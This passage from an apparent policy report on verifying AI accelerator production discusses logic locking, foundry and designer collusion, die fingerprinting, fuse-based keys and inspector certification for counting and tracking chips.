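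An attacker with the locked layout and one working chip can use software to compare their outputs and rule out every code that would give a wrong answer. This attack broke many early locks. Researchers responded with locks in which each wrong code fails on very few inputs, so ruling them out takes far longer. Others then found ways to identify the added circuits and remove them. A foundry is well placed to do this because it has the layout.

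A foundry could also tamper with the random-number circuit so that every die generates the same key pair and one unlocking message works on all of them. The owner would notice identical public keys, so a careful foundry would instead make the circuit follow a secret sequence that looks random. The owner might expose the change by opening a few dies and comparing their circuits with the design, although a small change could be hard to find.

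Even a perfect lock protects only the party that holds the unlocking key. The table traces the messages in Secure Split-Test, assuming the lock works.

| Message | If the foundry cheats alone | If the designer helps |
|---|---|---|
| The die's random number, encrypted for the owner | The foundry can't read it | The designer decrypts it for the foundry |
| The die's identifier and scrambled result | The owner sees each die that needs a key | They leave hidden dies out of the declared log |
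| The owner's pass or fail decision | The foundry can't pass off a good die as scrap and use it | The designer records a good die as a failure |
| The unlocking key | Extra dies stay locked | The designer unlocks them |

The scheme assumes that the designer wants an honest count because it loses money when the foundry sells extra chips. A government that wants secret accelerators can remove that incentive by paying both companies or ordering them to cooperate. An inspector who later reviewed the designer's log would then find a consistent record that omits the hidden dies.

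A neutral body could take over the designer's role, as suggested earlier, or the lock could require approval from both. The designer would approve a die for commercial reasons, and the neutral body would approve it after adding it to the register. The designer could then keep its key, and the neutral body could refuse undeclared dies. Strict deadlines and an appeals process might make governments more willing to accept the risk of delays.

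### What inspectors would need at enrollment

The fab could record a fingerprint for each die and commit to the whole list. Inspectors could then reread a random sample on their own equipment instead of creating every key or measuring every die themselves. As with the earlier samples, rereading 300 dies would probably expose a list in which 1% of the fingerprints were false. At 256 bytes each, the fingerprints of 63,000 dies would need only 16 megabytes.

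As with fused numbers, the fab should do this early in wafer sort, so that inspectors can also recognise a rejected die if they find it in a server.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make similar proposals for security processors that would enforce rules on AI chips. They want someone other than the manufacturer to test every processor, and they want chips from each production line sent to randomly chosen test sites. A cheating fab would then have to corrupt several sites or the random choice. They also propose detailed tests on about one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, that rate would give a 63% chance of testing at least one of them, and testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%.

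Inspectors could issue their own certificates for signing keys. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, is drafting a specification that lets a data center operator certify a device when it arrives. The operator trusts the vendor's certificate only for that step, and its own afterwards. Inspectors could do the same on the test floor. The draft has contributors from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom, but several parts are still unwritten. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says the company's ConnectX-8 network card already has room for customers' certificates.

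A new certificate alone would not help if the maker had kept a copy of the private key. The draft points to a solution in Caliptra, an open-source security design for chips that lets the owner program extra random bits into a device's fuses. The device combines these bits with its original secret to make a new key. If inspectors supplied the bits through equipment that the fab couldn't monitor, a saved copy of the original secret would no longer be enough to imitate the chip. Inspectors would have to check that the chip used their bits and that nobody could read them back.

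| Method | What inspectors need to witness | What they need to hold | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Their own random bits going into the fuses | The new public key, listed beside the die's identifier | A laboratory could extract the key |
| Memory fingerprint | First readings of a random sample on their own equipment | The fingerprints, or a commitment to them | Aging, or a device that imitates the pattern |
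| Wafer-sort measurements | Prompt retests of a random sample | A commitment to every die's measurements | Nobody has shown that it works for packaged accelerators |
| Remote unlocking | Checks that sampled dies contain a working lock | A key without which no die unlocks | The fab could secretly make a version without the lock |

Inspectors would have to guard any fingerprint data they held, because anyone who stole the full fingerprints could try to imitate the chips. If a chip also used its start-up pattern to protect customers' data, the theft could expose that data too. The maker could avoid exposing customers' data by reserving a separate block of memory for inspections.

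Inspectors can no longer witness the enrollment of accelerators already in use, but they could still challenge each H100 on their first visit and record its public key. On later visits they would know whether the same GPU was still there, even if someone had changed its board or labels. They could not tell from the key whether the fab had declared the die.
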